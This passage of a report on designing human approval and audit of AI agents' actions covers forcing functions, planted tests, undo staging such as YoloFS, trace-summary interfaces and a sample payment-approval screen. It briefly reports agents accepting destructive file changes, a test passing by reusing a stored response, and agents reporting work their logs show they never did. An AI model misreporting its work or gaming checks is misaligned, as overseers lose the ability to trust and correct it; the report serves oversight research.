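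Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts also show whether the user can reverse an action. But they did not test whether such a label improves detection, and a mistaken "reversible" label could make people less careful about an action they can't undo.

### Making people think before they click

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an AI system's suggestion, for example by making them answer first or wait. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these steps than when they were simply shown an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction might pick a less effective one.

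The alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Answering first took people under time pressure 14 seconds longer per puzzle, or 23 cents at $1 a minute. For the earlier invoice, which had a 1 in 200 chance of losing $2,000, the extra step would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate by 2.3 percentage points. It could never pay for itself on an ordinary file read, where the whole expected loss was 10 cents.

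Neither experiment involved approving an agent's actions, and the method doesn't suit every action. Few people could say in advance which shell command an agent should run, but someone paying an invoice can look up the amount owed and the supplier's account number before seeing what the agent proposes.

Changing a warning's appearance reduces habituation but not learned distrust. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention dropped sharply, with some recovery overnight, but it dropped less when the warnings kept changing. In a later three-week experiment by much of the same team, phone users also kept heeding permission warnings for longer when the warnings varied.

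Airports already test screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. An organisation could plant similar tests in permission prompts by changing only the text, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Judging by Wolfe's laboratory searches, this would increase both detection and false alarms.

The rule for setting β explains why reviewers would block more harmful actions and also more acceptable ones. Suppose 5 in 1,000 real actions are harmful and an organisation adds 10 harmful ones as tests. Acceptable actions now outnumber harmful ones by about 66 to 1 instead of 199 to 1. If missing a test matters to reviewers as much as missing real harm, they should block on about a third of the evidence they needed before. They will catch more harmful actions even if they are no better at telling harmful actions from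 acceptable ones.

Planted tests also take a long time to measure one person's skill. Estimating a hit rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 of them. A reviewer who answers 50 prompts a day, one in 100 of them planted, would need 200 working days to see that many, so most organisations would have to pool results from several reviewers.

### Holding an action back, or undoing it

A designer can also give people more time to decide. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than the code that will produce it. They proposed letting the agent act first if a person can undo the action. Their design groups related actions and saves the state of the system between groups, so a user can reverse a whole group at once. If an email service offers no reliable undo, the software saves a copy of each message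 before the agent deletes it. Such copies would have let Yue restore her inbox whatever happened to the trash folder.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a 2026 filesystem that applies similar ideas to every file an agent can reach. The table compares how YoloFS handles a deletion with how a mail program could delay a message.

| Stage | Deleting a file in YoloFS | Sending an email with a delay |
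|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | The file disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk | The message goes to an outbox with a release time |
| The software makes a record | It logs the deletion and takes a snapshot after the command | It lists the recipients, the attachments and the time left |
| The agent carries on | It works as if the file were gone, and can return to an earlier snapshot | It can do other work, but nobody can reply yet |
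| A person reviews | They see every file the agent added, changed or deleted, then accept or reject the changes | They can cancel or edit the message |
| The action takes effect | If they accept, the software deletes the real file, and only a backup can restore it | The recipient gets the message, and cancelling no longer works |

YoloFS holds a deletion until a person accepts it, whereas a delayed email goes out when the time is up, even if nobody has looked at it. Gmail's "Undo Send" waits at most 30 seconds, which is long enough to catch a mistake the sender notices at once but of little use to someone who checks on an agent every hour. Keeping each email as a draft until a person sends it is safer, but it delays every routine reply.

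To test YoloFS, its developers gave Claude Code 11 ordinary jobs, such as running a code formatter, in which the command secretly deleted or overwrote other files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten jobs. With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command, and in eight jobs it noticed the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal. In one of these, a script copied a program's source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be part of the job.

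In those three cases the real files were still safe, because a person could reject the changes. But no people took part in the test, so it doesn't show how many would have rejected them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A reviewer facing hundreds of changed files at the end of a long session would be in much the same position as the people who missed most of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

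The evidence that staging reduces interruptions is better. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed permission an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, with about the same success rate. YoloFS permissions cover a file or folder rather than a command, so a user's answer still applies when the agent tries another command on the same file.

Undo can't take back a password or other secret once someone else has it, so YoloFS prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files. Patil and colleagues mention deleting a message from the workplace chat service Slack as a form of undo, but deleting it is too late if someone has already read it. Where undo isn't possible, they recommend limiting the potential damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it.

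Such failures are common among the incidents people report. The YoloFS developers reviewed reports of agents misusing files. Of those where they could determine the outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% were easy to fix.

### Faster checking, but few extra catches

After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise an agent's finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.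 Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

The third study tested a new interface that included the checklist and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the log and highlighted screenshots. Another 12 people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw four with the agent's ordinary trace and four with the new interface. The last column gives Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large.

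| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 | |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
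| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The first two rows are calculated from the averages in the paper. They show that people caught no more errors with the new interface, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People found errors about 40 seconds sooner, but with so few participants, even that difference could be due to chance.

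The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably more confident when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so low confidence was a useful sign that someone should check again. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. One possible reason is the green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met by its own account. A requirement could get a tick even if the agent had failed to meet it.

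*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them with the same searches and filters, so a reviewer can spot and correct a wrong setting on the page. This leaves much less to read, because in 96 recorded tasks, agents visited about five pages per task but only about two of those supported the answer.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary display with source links for another four. When they got the answer right, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without. They gave correct final answers in 82% of tasks with HANSEL and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without. Their confidence rose far more than their accuracy, from 4.8 out of 7 without HANSEL to 6.1 with it. Zhang and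 colleagues noticed that some people accepted the answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were right.

HANSEL also missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant. It reopens live pages, where a price or an account number may have changed since the agent saw it, so an auditor would also need a stored copy.

Software can also suggest which of an agent's decisions a person should check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed a method that groups each request with the agent's actions and responses and links each item to its source. They tested it on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. AI models read the record up to the objection and tried to identify the decision that needed checking and the evidence for it.

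All eight models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the method. Depending on the model, they did so in 34% to 55% of sessions without it and 37% to 61% with it. The method was particularly useful for long records, where three of the models had done much worse without it. But even the best models missed all the relevant evidence in 39% of sessions, so a person who read only what they flagged would often miss it too.

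Sun and colleagues describe five research tasks in which Codex revealed a problem only when it used their method. In one, a test of an online service had passed by reusing a stored response, without contacting the service. These cases show how the method could help, but the problems were already known, so the cases can't show how often it would find new ones. The study also did not measure whether human reviewers made better decisions with this help.

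### Approving a payment, and auditing it the next day

Suppose an agent prepares a $4,800 payment to a supplier, Larch Paper, using a new account number that arrived by email. The change could be routine or a common kind of fraud. The screens below combine the best-supported designs, although nobody has tested either combination. The first step would be too slow to use for every small bill, so a company might use it only for large payments and changed account details.

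| On the approval screen | Reason |
|---|---|
| A blank form, shown first, asks for the amount owed and the last four digits of the account, which the reviewer copies from the order and the supplier's file | People who answered before seeing advice agreed with bad advice less often |
| The owner's instruction: "Pay invoices that match an order and a delivery" | It was part of the screen with the highest hit rate in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues |
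| "$4,800 to Larch Paper, account ending 2291", taken from the payment software and not from the agent's message | Doctors asking for approval of antibiotics often misreported important information |
| "This account number came from an email on Tuesday. The last 11 payments went to an account ending 6054", with links to both records | Spelling out the consequence may have raised the hit rate beyond what a full log achieved |
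| "The bank will send this at 5 p.m. You can cancel until then, but may not get the money back afterwards" | Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clear, and the delay gives the reviewer time to phone the supplier |
| Buttons to pay, refuse this payment, stop using this account, or give the agent another instruction | Refusing one action doesn't tell the agent whether the whole approach is wrong, and users in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted more than yes or no |
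| No "always allow" button | Wang and colleagues found that such clicks steadily widen an agent's permissions, with no systematic way to narrow them again |

If the reviewer approves the payment, someone else can audit it the next morning. Any complaint from the supplier should go straight to a person who can try to recall the money, without waiting for the audit.

| On the audit screen | Reason |
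|---|---|
| What the approver saw and how long they took, with any later complaint hidden until the auditor has judged the approval | Anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when they read that the harm was permanent |
| The bank's record of the payment beside the agent's report | Agents sometimes report work that their logs show they never did |
| Stored copies of the order, delivery record and email, with the relevant lines highlighted | People using HANSEL reached correct answers faster when they could go straight to the evidence |
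| "Assumed: the new account belongs to Larch Paper. Not checked: who sent the email", with no green ticks | People missed the aquarium agent's assumptions, and ticks may have added to false confidence in the later study |
| A question asking what the auditor tested, instead of how confident they are | In *Looks Fine to Me*, what people tested mattered more than how confident they were |
| A button that stops further payments to the account before anyone has finished investigating | Knight Capital's losses grew while staff looked for the fault |
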